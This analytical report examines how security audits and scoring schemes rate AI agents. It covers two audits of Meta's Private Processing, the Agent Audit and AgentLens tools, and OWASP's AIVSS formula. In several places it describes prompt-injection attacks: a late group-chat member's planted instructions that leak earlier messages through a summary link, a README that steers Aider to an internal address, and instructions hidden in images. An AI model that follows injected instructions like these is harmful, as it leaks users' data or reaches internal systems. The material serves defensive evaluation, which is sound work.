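The firms gave the same rating in only one of seven cases, partly because their scales differ. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, while NCC Group's overall rating also reflects how hard a weakness is to exploit. In three of the four cases that Trail of Bits rated high and NCC Group rated low, NCC Group also considered the potential impact high. It judged two of those three hard to exploit and could not determine the difficulty of the third.

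In the fourth case, the settings file from finding 13, the firms disagreed about the harm itself. NCC Group found that someone could change network addresses and port numbers without detection, and rated the impact low. Trail of Bits found that someone could use the same file to run malicious code. The assessed severity therefore depended on how far the auditor had pursued the weakness.

NCC Group's ratings do not follow a fixed formula either. NCC Group gave both the expiry problem and the firmware problem a high impact and low exploitability, but rated the expiry problem medium overall and the firmware problem low. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the overall rating includes other factors and serves as a recommended order for fixing the problems. The ratings are reasonable for that purpose, but a readiness score uses them as if they were measurements on a common scale.

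Three more pairs of findings are similar but not clearly the same. For example, Trail of Bits objected to input and output ports that a malicious hypervisor could exploit, and NCC Group objected to network interfaces that the hypervisor could add. Both involve unnecessary hardware connections, but fixing one would not fix the other. Seven is therefore a safer count of matching pairs than ten, which would include these three.

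The totals also depend on what each firm counts as a finding. NCC Group recommended reproducible builds in its conclusions but did not list their absence as a finding, while Trail of Bits listed it as finding 18 and rated it high. Trail of Bits also reported separate findings for the keys that protect relayed requests and the keys behind the anonymous tokens that limit each phone's use of the service. NCC Group's retest describes one fix for the configuration of both.

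Four of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings have no clear match in NCC Group's list. One of these is finding 17, in which a malicious hypervisor gives the virtual machine a false description of its hardware. The description can contain instructions that read or change protected memory during startup, and Trail of Bits confirmed in a test that it could write to memory this way. NCC Group does not list this attack, although it spent more days on its audit.

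### Estimating what neither firm found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can be applied to two audits. NCC Group found 7 of the 28 weaknesses on Trail of Bits' list, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses in the system, its 21 findings imply a total of 84:

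28 × 21 / 7 = 84

Together the firms found 28 + 21 − 7 = 42 different weaknesses, so an estimated total of 84 would leave another 42 undiscovered. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the two firms' findings match. With ten matches instead of seven, the total falls to about 59, of which the firms found 39, leaving about 20.

The calculation also assumes that the firms searched independently and that every weakness was equally likely to be found. The second assumption is false because the firms' scopes differed. Trail of Bits did not review the filter that keeps private data out of exported logs, and it excluded attempts by WhatsApp users to bypass guardrails or extract system prompts through prompt injection. NCC Group covered both areas and reported two findings on the log filter and one on prompt injection.

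The prompt injection finding involved a person who joins a group chat late and cannot see its earlier messages. That person could post instructions that made the model put parts of the earlier conversation into a link in another member's summary. If that member clicked the link, the text would go to the attacker's server. Meta fixed this by making links in summaries unclickable.

These three findings count in the calculation as weaknesses that Trail of Bits missed, although the firm had not been looking for them. Without them, the estimate drops to 28 × 18 / 7 = 72. Other differences in scope probably still inflate this figure, but the reports do not contain enough information to correct for them fully.

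Some errors instead make the estimated total too small. Two competent firms are both likely to notice the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap between their findings. Both also relied on Meta's design documents and had access to its engineers, who may have directed them to the same problems. The number 84 is therefore not a usable estimate of what remains. Even a correct total would include many informational items that no attacker could exploit directly.

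### Scoring by deduction

A simple way to turn a list of findings into a score is to start at 100 and subtract points for each open finding. Suppose the deductions, which are invented for this example, are 10 points for a high-severity finding, 4 for a medium one, 1 for a low one and 0 for an informational one. The deductions for Trail of Bits' original list then add up to 8 × 10 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 100 points, so the system scores 0. If every deduction is halved, the system scores 50.

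| Findings used | Deductions of 10, 4 and 1 | Deductions of 5, 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, before repairs | 0 | 50 |
| NCC Group, before repairs | 74 | 87 |
| Both lists merged, before repairs | −18 | 41 |
| Trail of Bits, after fix review | 77 | 88.5 |
| NCC Group, after retest | 96 | 98 |
| Either list, if Meta repaired everything | 100 | 100 |

Each of the seven weaknesses reported in both audits appears once in the merged list, with the higher of its two ratings. In the scores after review, partly repaired findings and accepted risks count as fully open.

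With a release threshold of 70 and the larger deductions, the system fails on Trail of Bits' findings and passes on NCC Group's. Switching auditors changes the score by 74 points, more than the 50 points that Trail of Bits' score gains when the deductions are halved. The choice of weights is still a serious problem, because nothing in either audit shows that a high-severity finding should deduct 10 points rather than 5.

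The score penalises a developer for commissioning more audit work. With the smaller deductions, adding NCC Group's findings to Trail of Bits' lowers the score from 50 to 41, although the second audit only revealed weaknesses that already existed. A cursory audit that found only two low-severity flaws would give a score of 98 with the larger deductions, and a system that nobody had examined would score 100.

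Dividing findings by days of work does not solve this. Trail of Bits reported about 0.47 findings per day of its main review, and NCC Group about 0.18 per day. By that measure, the system looks about two and a half times as bad in the Trail of Bits audit. Dividing by days also does not adjust for differences in scope, method or what counts as a finding.

The score also depends on how it treats partial repairs. With the larger deductions, the score after Trail of Bits' fix review is 77, but it would be 97 if partly repaired findings counted as closed. The 20-point difference comes entirely from findings 10 and 18, both high severity, so a developer could gain those points without finishing either repair.

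After full repair, the score is 100 under both sets of deductions. A perfect score would be good evidence that Meta had fixed the known findings, if the auditors had checked the repairs. It would not account for weaknesses that both firms missed, and the small overlap between their lists is a reason to expect that such weaknesses exist.

Deductions are more useful for tracking progress on a single list of findings. The rise from 0 to 77 on Trail of Bits' findings reflects real repairs, because the firm, the findings and the ratings stayed the same. Scores for two products audited by different firms lack that common basis.

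### How the audits age

Both firms examined a system that was still changing. NCC Group reviewed the code as it was when its work began and warned that the launch version might differ. Both final reports are dated 26 August 2025, six months after Trail of Bits finished its main review and three months after its last fix review. A score based on the February findings would apply to a version that Meta substantially repaired before launch.

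Some of the changes came from repairs. NCC Group had found that a set of software libraries on the machine that runs the model lacked standard protections against memory attacks. By the time NCC Group retested the system in April, Meta had switched to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. NCC Group still marked the original finding as not fixed, and Meta accepted the risk. A score that included this finding would deduct points for a weakness in software that Meta had largely replaced, while the replacement had received only a retest.

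Meta also put the main service inside an additional container to isolate it within the virtual machine. NCC Group accepted this as a fix for one of its findings. Trail of Bits had commented on plans for such containers but did not review the implementation, so its audit provides little evidence about that part of the later design.

How a change affects an old finding depends on what the finding is about. At the time of the audit, Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of Meta's openly available models, wrote the summaries. Replacing it would not affect the finding about AMD chips, but it could change how the service responds to prompt injection. NCC Group also warned about a future version that accepted images, because an attacker could hide instructions in a harmless-looking meme and get a user to post it in a private group. NCC Group's favourable assessment of prompt injection would not apply to that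 version, because the one it audited sent only text to the model.

Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system developed, including one of the NVIDIA chips' attestation once Meta had fully implemented it. Unusually, Private Processing's transparency system already records a fingerprint of each software image and model. If auditors published the fingerprints of the versions they had examined, outsiders could check whether the audited version was still in use. Neither firm included the fingerprints in its description of what it had audited.

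## Automated audits of agent code: Agent Audit and AgentLens

The two audits of Private Processing took weeks of expert work, and Meta kept changing the system afterwards. Automated tools can repeat a narrower examination after every change. Most use static analysis, which reads the code and settings without running the program. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static analyser for agents written mainly in Python. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a slower tool that also runs the agent to see whether an attack works.

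### How Agent Audit examines an agent

Agent Audit has separate scanners for Python code, credentials, configuration files and privileges. The Python scanner uses taint analysis, which traces untrusted input to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. For example, the sample report on Agent Audit's package page has a finding at line 21 of `agent.py`, which runs the contents of a variable named `command` in the operating system's shell.

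Suppose the line belongs to a function that the model can call as a tool, with `command` as its input. The model generates the input, which a prompt injection may have influenced. The scanner marks the input as untrusted, traces it through the function, and reports a finding if the input reaches the shell.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence value, which starts at 0.90 in a tool function and 0.55 elsewhere. If the code appears to make the input safe, Agent Audit multiplies the value by 0.20. One safeguard it accepts is `shlex.quote()`, which stops the shell from treating the input as several commands. Another is `isinstance()`, which only checks the input's data type. A malicious command is text, so it would pass a check for text. Without other adjustments, that check would still lower the confidence of a finding in a tool function to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and Agent Audit hides findings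 below 0.30.

Agent Audit puts findings that score at least 0.30 in a tier called INFO, those that score at least 0.60 in WARN, and those that score at least 0.92 in BLOCK. In the sample report, line 21 is in the BLOCK tier under rule AGENT-001, command injection, which has critical severity. The report lists 19 findings in two files and combines them into a "Risk Score" of 8.4 out of 10, but the package page doesn't give the formula. Developers can make the software build fail whenever Agent Audit reports a finding of high severity or above.

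The credential scanner checks text against more than 40 patterns for passwords and access keys. It discards strings that are too regular to be real keys and assigns lower confidence to matches in test files.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. An MCP configuration file lists the servers that provide the tools and what they may access. Agent Audit checks whether a server can read too much of the disk, lacks a login or comes from an unverified source. The privilege scanner looks for excessive permissions on the host machine, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password.

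Agent Audit's main technical limit is that its taint analysis works only within a single function. If one function receives untrusted text and another runs it, the tool can't trace the connection. It also analyses JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns.

### How many flaws it finds

Agent Audit's developers built their own test set of 22 samples with 42 known flaws, based on published vulnerabilities, patterns in production code and attacks on MCP configurations. They compared their tool with Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose analysers.

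| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to scan 22,009 lines | 0.87 s | 5.94 s | 0.90 s |

Agent Audit found 95.2% of the flaws (its recall), and 40 of its 46 reports, or 87.0%, were correct (its precision).

Bandit's results add up to 37 flaws instead of 42. *Security linting for AI agents*, a website for an earlier version of Agent Audit, lists the same 29.7% recall for Bandit on an older set of 19 samples. All the recall figures on that site are consistent with a total of 37 flaws, so the newer Bandit result was probably carried over from the older set. If so, the test set grew by five flaws while Agent Audit grew from 49 rules to 57. The number of flaws Agent Audit detected rose from 35 to 40, while Semgrep's stayed at 10. When the same people add rules and test cases together,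 high recall mainly shows that the tool detects the flaws they had in mind.

The test set identifies each flaw by file and line number, which works better for a flaw in a single line than for a chain of weaknesses like the one in ChatGPT Agent. Its samples also contain far less harmless code than a real project does, so false alarms may make up a larger share of the reports in practice.

The choice of test set can greatly change how well a tool appears to perform. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that static analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one set, but 80–94% in another that was built from analysers' own flags.

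A test by a separate team supports the claim that general-purpose tools miss most agent flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote agent-specific rules for Semgrep and for CodeQL, another analyser, and tested them on 217 published flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. The rules raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The team collected the flaws only after finishing the rules, so these results are a better guide to unfamiliar flaws than Agent Audit's 95%. But the set covers only disclosed flaws in one product. On live code, the rules also produced so many doubtful reports that people had to sort through them by hand.

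Excess privilege is especially hard to detect by rule, because it depends on what the task needs. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), who include one of Agent Audit's developers, tested a simple rule-based scanner on 1,187 agent configurations. The scanner, which was not Agent Audit, achieved an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission as excessive. In one of the six sources of test data, the permission that the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that looked only at position found all 510 excess permissions there without a false alarm.

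### How AgentLens tests a suspected weakness

A dangerous operation in the code may be harmless because something else guards it. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours in open-source agents. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one awaited a decision. Protections or limits on use made the other 20 acceptable under the test conditions.

AgentLens tries to separate these cases by attacking the running agent. Its threat model assumes a trusted auditor, such as a maintainer, who has the agent's source code, prompts, settings and defences. The attacker may be a user who types instructions, or someone who plants text in a document or tool response that the agent reads. Despite the auditor's full access, the test attacks have to enter through the agent's normal channels.

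AgentLens first builds a graph of the agent. Each node is a component, such as a function or tool, and each link shows that one component calls another, sends it data or controls whether it runs. AgentLens then attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes. It takes some from public vulnerability reports and finds others by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scan the source code. It also adds the agent's guardrails, such as input filters and requests for approval.

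It then searches the graph for paths from a point where outside text enters to a critical operation, such as running a command. If there is too little time to test every path, AgentLens ranks them by this formula:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the sum of the ratings of its weaknesses, and its length reflects how many components the attack must pass through. AgentLens divides severity and length by their highest values among the paths. Unlike a total for the whole product, the severity sum includes only weaknesses on the same possible route of attack. Lv and colleagues tested every path in their evaluation, so the ranking didn't affect which vulnerabilities they confirmed.

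For each path, a language model writes an attack and works it into a conversation of up to five turns that resembles an ordinary task. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's own defences on and checks for a security violation, using conditions the researchers set beforehand. Security experts then review the results.

One confirmed vulnerability was in Aider, an open-source coding agent. The function `check_for_urls()` finds web addresses in the user's request, asks the user to confirm, and passes them on, and `scrape()` then fetches the page. Neither function checks whether the address belongs to an internal network. AgentLens combined the two missing checks into one attack path and prepared a README file (a software project's introductory document) that gave an internal address as the location of some documentation. On a cloud server, a program can use that address to obtain the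 machine's credentials.

Over four turns, AgentLens prompted Aider to read the file, write code to fetch the documentation, and create and run a test. Aider sent requests to the internal address. The researchers reported the vulnerability, which is now listed as CVE-2026-10177 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

The test conversation included a request for Aider to fetch the address, and the user had to approve the fetch. An attacker who controlled only the README would still need a user to request and approve it. The test shows that a check is missing, but not how likely a real attack is to succeed.

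### What AgentLens confirmed

Lv and colleagues applied AgentLens to five widely used coding agents.

| Agent | Components with possible weaknesses | Paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
| **Total** | **535** | **70** | **44** | **200** |

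An AgentLens audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average, while Agent Audit's scan took under a second. Of the 44 vulnerabilities, 12 have public CVE identifiers. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these agents, so the number AgentLens missed is unknown.

To measure recall, the researchers selected 20 published vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 (75%) and raised no false alarms. Without the rest of the system, Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AgentLens, found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. AgentLens is therefore unlikely to have succeeded just because the model remembered the published reports. The test leaves out undisclosed flaws, and the researchers chose only cases with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about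 53% to 89%.

The researchers also compared three tools on Aider and on Langflow, a program for building AI applications. AgentFuzz, an earlier tool, looks for a single prompt that can trigger a dangerous operation.

| Confirmed vulnerabilities | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which its credential scanner is supposed to treat with less confidence. The comparison suggests that the 87% precision measured on its developers' own test set may not hold on other code. But the AgentLens team ran all three tools and judged the findings itself, using a standard that favours tools that demonstrate attacks. An auditor who also counts excessive permissions as findings might rate Agent Audit higher.

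### How scanner errors change a score

Suppose a system has 20 equally severe flaws, and its score starts at 100 and drops 2 points for each reported finding. A perfect scanner would report all 20 flaws, for a score of 60. The other scanners in this example make different mistakes.

| Scanner | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Misses five flaws | 15 | 0 | 70 |
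| Raises ten false alarms | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Misses five flaws and raises five false alarms | 15 | 5 | 60 |

Missed flaws raise the score and false alarms lower it. In the last row these errors cancel, so the score is correct even though a quarter of the reports are wrong and a quarter of the flaws are missing. The number of findings equals the number of real flaws multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so the count is correct whenever recall and precision are equal. If a reviewer then dismisses the five false alarms, the list of findings becomes more accurate, but the score rises to 70, which is too high.

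A hard block is no safer from these errors, because a missed critical flaw can't trigger it and a single false alarm can stop a release.

Raw counts are also a poor basis for comparing products. Agent Audit's README lists 155 findings in CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, and four in damn-vulnerable-llm-agent, which is insecure by design. Deducting a fixed amount per finding would therefore give the insecure agent a much better security score. In the AgentLens evaluation, Goose had almost ten times as many components with possible weaknesses as Roo-Code, but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities.

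The score can change when the scanner changes, even if the system stays the same. When Cui ran a newer version of a scanner on the same copies of five projects, the number of operations it selected for closer study fell from 531 to 508. New rules raise counts. USC's *agent-audit* page reports 13,947 findings from a scan of 18,899 OpenClaw add-ons in March 2026, including 1,845 hits from seven new rules. If each hit counts as one finding, about 13% of the total came from rules that an earlier scan would have lacked. Switching to another scanner can change the results even more. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 add-ons.

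Agent Audit's settings can also affect a readiness score. The tool can save the current findings as a baseline and then report only new ones, so that developers don't get repeated warnings about old problems. A score computed from that report would leave out all the old flaws, including any that haven't been fixed.

To see whether a new release is safer, a developer can scan the old and new releases with the same scanner version and settings. With AgentLens, one scan of each may not be enough. In five runs on the same version of Aider, with the graph held fixed, AgentLens confirmed seven vulnerabilities in four runs and eight in the other. A difference of one finding between releases could therefore come from the scanner alone.

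## Scoring one finding: the OWASP formula for AI agents

Agent Audit and AgentLens produce lists of findings, but somebody has to judge how serious each finding is. CVSS doesn't separately measure how independently the affected program can act, which matters a great deal for agents. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore raises a finding's CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

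AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the system was still a draft and that OWASP expected version 1.0 in 2026. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March, and that still appears to be the latest version.

### The formula

The assessor scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor is rated 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited, and 1 if fully present.

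| Factor | Earns 0 | Earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | none, or read-only | broad and powerful, such as cloud or database control |
| Language | structured inputs only | prompts directly drive planning and tools |
| Context | ignores its surroundings | broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
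| Non-determinism | fixed behaviour | high variance, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | fully traceable | nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | no memory | remembers across sessions |
| Identity | one fixed account | takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | works alone | complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | fixed configuration | can alter its tools or write and run code |

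Two equations turn the ratings into a score, which the assessor rounds to one decimal place:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because an attack on an agent often consists of ordinary language that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

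In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent on the public internet, and the agent uses its code tools to infect the company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. Eight factors score 1, while persistence and self-modification score 0.5 each, for a sum of 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52. Adding it to the CVSS score gives 9.9 with no mitigation.

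In another example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. Its CVSS score is only 2.1 because the direct damage is slight. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This raises the score to 7.1 and the severity from low to high.

Some facts about an agent enter the calculation twice. CVSS 4.0 separately rates harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems an attacker can reach through it. In the tool-misuse example, OWASP rates the harm to other systems as high because the agent connects to internal development tools. It then gives the agent the maximum score on the tools factor for access to the same tools. The double count makes little difference at a score of 9.4, which leaves only 0.6 points to add, but it could matter more for a flaw in the middle of the scale.

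### How much of the CVSS score survives

Before mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. If *a* stands for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, then:

score before mitigation = (1 − *a*) × CVSS + *a* × 10

In the tool-misuse example, *a* is 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, so the flaw's own severity has less than 13% of the weight. The table shows how the scores of three flaws change as the factor sum rises.

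| Factor sum and threat multiplier | CVSS 2.1 | CVSS 5.8 | CVSS 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, any multiplier | 2.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 5, with 0.97 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| 9, with 0.97 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 10, with 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If every factor is 1 and attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, the finding scores 10 whether the flaw is trivial or disastrous. Few agents will reach that extreme, but one of OWASP's examples has a factor sum of 9.5. Even at a sum of 9, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated critical under the default multiplier.

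OWASP's ten worked examples show the effect. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. High scores are expected because the scenarios are all meant to be serious, but a scale that puts everything in its top two bands is little help in deciding what to fix first.

OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order of findings and tells assessors to prioritize by the new order. Only one pair in its examples changes places. The cascading-failures example, in which a crafted message crashes a series of agents, rises from 7.1 to 9.4. It overtakes the identity-impersonation example, a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both end up critical, and OWASP tells assessors to treat findings in the same band as equivalent.

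It is unclear whether the factors rate the agent or the attack, and this affects whether the formula can change the order of one agent's findings. The rubric's wording is about what the agent can do, which suggests one set of ratings for all its findings. If the multipliers were also the same, the formula would keep the findings in CVSS order and only narrow the gaps between their scores. But the worked examples sometimes rate the attack instead. A poisoned software library gets 0 for language because "natural language plays no role" in the attack, regardless of its role in the agent. Two assessors who read the rubric differently could therefore rank the same audit's findings differently.

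The formula also has no term for a chain of weaknesses like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. In the illustration of that chain, two software flaws were rated 2.0 each and the hijacking weakness 5.0. If the agent's factors add up to 8 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the software flaws score 8.2 each and the hijacking weakness 8.9. The higher scores draw attention to the software flaws, but an unrelated flaw rated 1.0 would also rise to 8.0 in the same agent.

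The formula is more useful to a company that runs many agents. If the same flaw appears in a read-only search assistant and in an agent that controls a database, AIVSS gives the database agent a higher score, and the company should probably fix that agent first.

### What a safeguard is worth

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor" and adds to it for the agent's capabilities. But the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, so the final score can be lower than the CVSS score. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse score becomes 9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. Even partial mitigation lowers it to 8.2.

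A lower score is reasonable if the safeguards work, and OWASP may intend the floor to apply only before mitigation. The size of the reduction is harder to defend. A finding with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, so it cannot be rated high or critical, however severe the flaw. If a company does not release systems with open high-severity findings, a release can depend on one judgement about the safeguards.

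OWASP requires strong safeguards to be validated and consistently enforceable in real operation, and the assessor must assume weak mitigation until somebody demonstrates otherwise. But a safeguard tested only with replayed injections could look strong and still fail against revised ones, as the models did in Perplexity's BrowseSafe++ experiments.

OWASP says the factor cannot go below 0.67 because no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's unpredictable behaviour adds. The designers chose this value by consensus, and OWASP calls it provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work. OWASP's reason covers only the risk the agent adds, but the discount also applies to the conventional flaw. If the discount applied only to the added risk, the tool-misuse example would score 9.8 with strong mitigation. This would keep the 0.67 minimum but give almost no credit for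 good safeguards.

A safeguard's effect on the score also depends on where the assessor records it. Suppose the company in the tool-misuse example makes a person approve every action. The rounded score stays at 9.9 if the assessor records this as a change in autonomy from 1 to 0, but falls to 6.6 if the assessor records it as strong mitigation. The rubric defines autonomy by whether a person must approve the agent's actions, but the formula doesn't prevent an assessor from counting approval as mitigation instead, or in both places.

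Restricting the agent lowers the score very little when the flaw is severe, because the uplift can add at most the difference between the CVSS score and 10. If the company also made all the agent's tools read-only, so that both autonomy and tools scored 0, the tool-misuse score would fall by only 0.1. In the assistant example, where the CVSS score is 2.1, cutting two factors from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 7.1 to 5.5. An assessor could also lower the severe flaw's CVSS score to reflect the new restrictions, and probably should, since an agent with read-only tools cannot infect anything.

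For findings such as the one that rises from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw, and warns that a patch alone will not reduce the score much. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, which patches seldom close completely, but poor advice for an ordinary flaw such as Aider's missing address check, where a complete patch removes the finding. The formula does not represent a complete patch well, since it would still return 6.3 if a patch in the assistant example lowered the CVSS score to 0.

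### Adding ratings that only give an order

AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings by severity but don't measure how much worse one finding is than another. A score of 8 is worse than a score of 6, but nobody has shown that the difference in severity equals that between 6 and 4. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

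Averaging severity levels makes sense only if the levels are equally far apart. Otherwise, the comparison between two products depends on numbers that somebody chose for convenience. Suppose one product has two medium findings, and another has one low and one high. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both products average 2. The numbers 1, 2 and 5 keep the same order but give the second product a worse average, 3 against 2. With 1, 4 and 5, the first product is worse, 4 against 3.

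OWASP forbids averaging AIVSS scores across findings, so a readiness score that does this breaks OWASP's own rules. It tells assessors to use each finding's severity band instead of the decimals in its score. OWASP gives no formula for rating a whole agent, but proposes that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to classify the agent as high, moderate or low risk. That classification determines how much review the agent needs before release.

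The same objection applies to the formula's ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, which are also ordinal. Adding them assumes that the step from no memory to session memory matters as much as the step from session memory to permanent memory, and that each of these steps matters as much as a step in autonomy or opacity. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, but the sum gives all ten factors the same weight.

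Any middle value between 0 and 1 keeps the three ratings in the same order, so 0.3 or 0.7 would represent the assessors' judgements as faithfully as 0.5. The table shows how much the choice matters by applying those values to four of OWASP's examples and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Example | CVSS | Middle value 0.3 | 0.5 (OWASP) | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
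| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Steered assistant | 2.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 moves identity impersonation back ahead of cascading failures, which removes the only change of order in the ten examples. It also drops the steered assistant from high to medium. Using 0.7 makes the poisoned memory critical. The scores shift by at most about 0.3 points, so the choice of 0.5 mainly affects findings near the edge of a band. The objection is sound, but for these examples it matters less than the compression at the top of the scale or the discount for mitigation.

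Adding the factors also means that each one raises the score by the same amount, regardless of the others. An agent that acts without approval but has no tools can do little harm outside its own conversation, and an agent with powerful tools can do little harm if a person checks every action. An agent that has powerful tools and acts without approval is much more dangerous than either.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scheme for rating jailbreaks that also adds ordinal ratings. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings from 0 to 3, for how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it applies, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy and to discover. The capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing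 new cannot earn a high grade by being easy to use. This limits how far a high rating can offset a low one, but the steps from 0 to 3 are still not known to be equal. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

### Doubts about the CVSS score itself

The best-known criticism of CVSS is *Towards Improving CVSS*, a paper by members of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, they argued that too many organisations use the base score, which describes only the flaw itself, to decide how much risk a vulnerability poses to them. Aitel (2019) recommended the paper to a security mailing list in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. Manion (2017) also criticised CVSS, in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, while he was a member of the group that develops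 it.

Other critics object to the arithmetic. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* faults the formula for lacking a justification, and finds no correlation between the scores and the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. The missing correlation is a weaker objection if CVSS measures only severity, because attackers may ignore a severe flaw. But it is a serious problem for an organisation that repairs flaws in order of score to reduce risk as fast as possible.

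According to the website dotat.at, CVSS version 3.1 combines impact and exploitability by addition, which is like "adding miles to minutes", and its formula is full of unexplained constants. The version 3.1 specification attributes the formula to an exercise by a working group at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the non-profit that maintains CVSS. The group described real vulnerabilities in terms of the metrics and assigned each to a severity group. If so, the constants reflect expert judgement about actual cases, which is a better basis than arbitrary choice but doesn't show that the scores predict harm. OWASP doesn't report a comparable exercise for its ten factors.

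Ratings also vary between assessors, and even for the same assessor over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated specific metrics inconsistently, even for some of the most common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated vulnerabilities from the first survey again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Inconsistencies in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2023). That percentage doesn't show how much the ratings changed. The study also predates CVSS 4.0, the version AIVSS requires, so it is only indirect evidence about that version. Most participants knew about the problems and still considered CVSS useful.

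PortSwigger's *JFrog argues vulnerability risk metrics need complete revamp* reports that the software company JFrog rated 64% of 50 prominent vulnerabilities as less severe than the US National Vulnerability Database did, often because an attack needed an unusual configuration. JFrog has its own assessments to promote, so the result is better evidence that the ratings disagree than of whose are right.

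The OWASP formula reduces the effect of disagreements about the CVSS score. In the tool-misuse example, two assessors whose CVSS scores differ by 2 points would differ by only about 0.25 points in the final score. But assessors can disagree about the factors instead, and those disagreements matter most when the CVSS score is low. For example, OWASP gives the steered assistant full marks for self-modification because the attack changes its goals. However, the rubric reserves full marks for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or run code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration. An assessor who chose 0.5 would get a final score of 6.7 instead of 7.1 and rate the finding medium instead of high.

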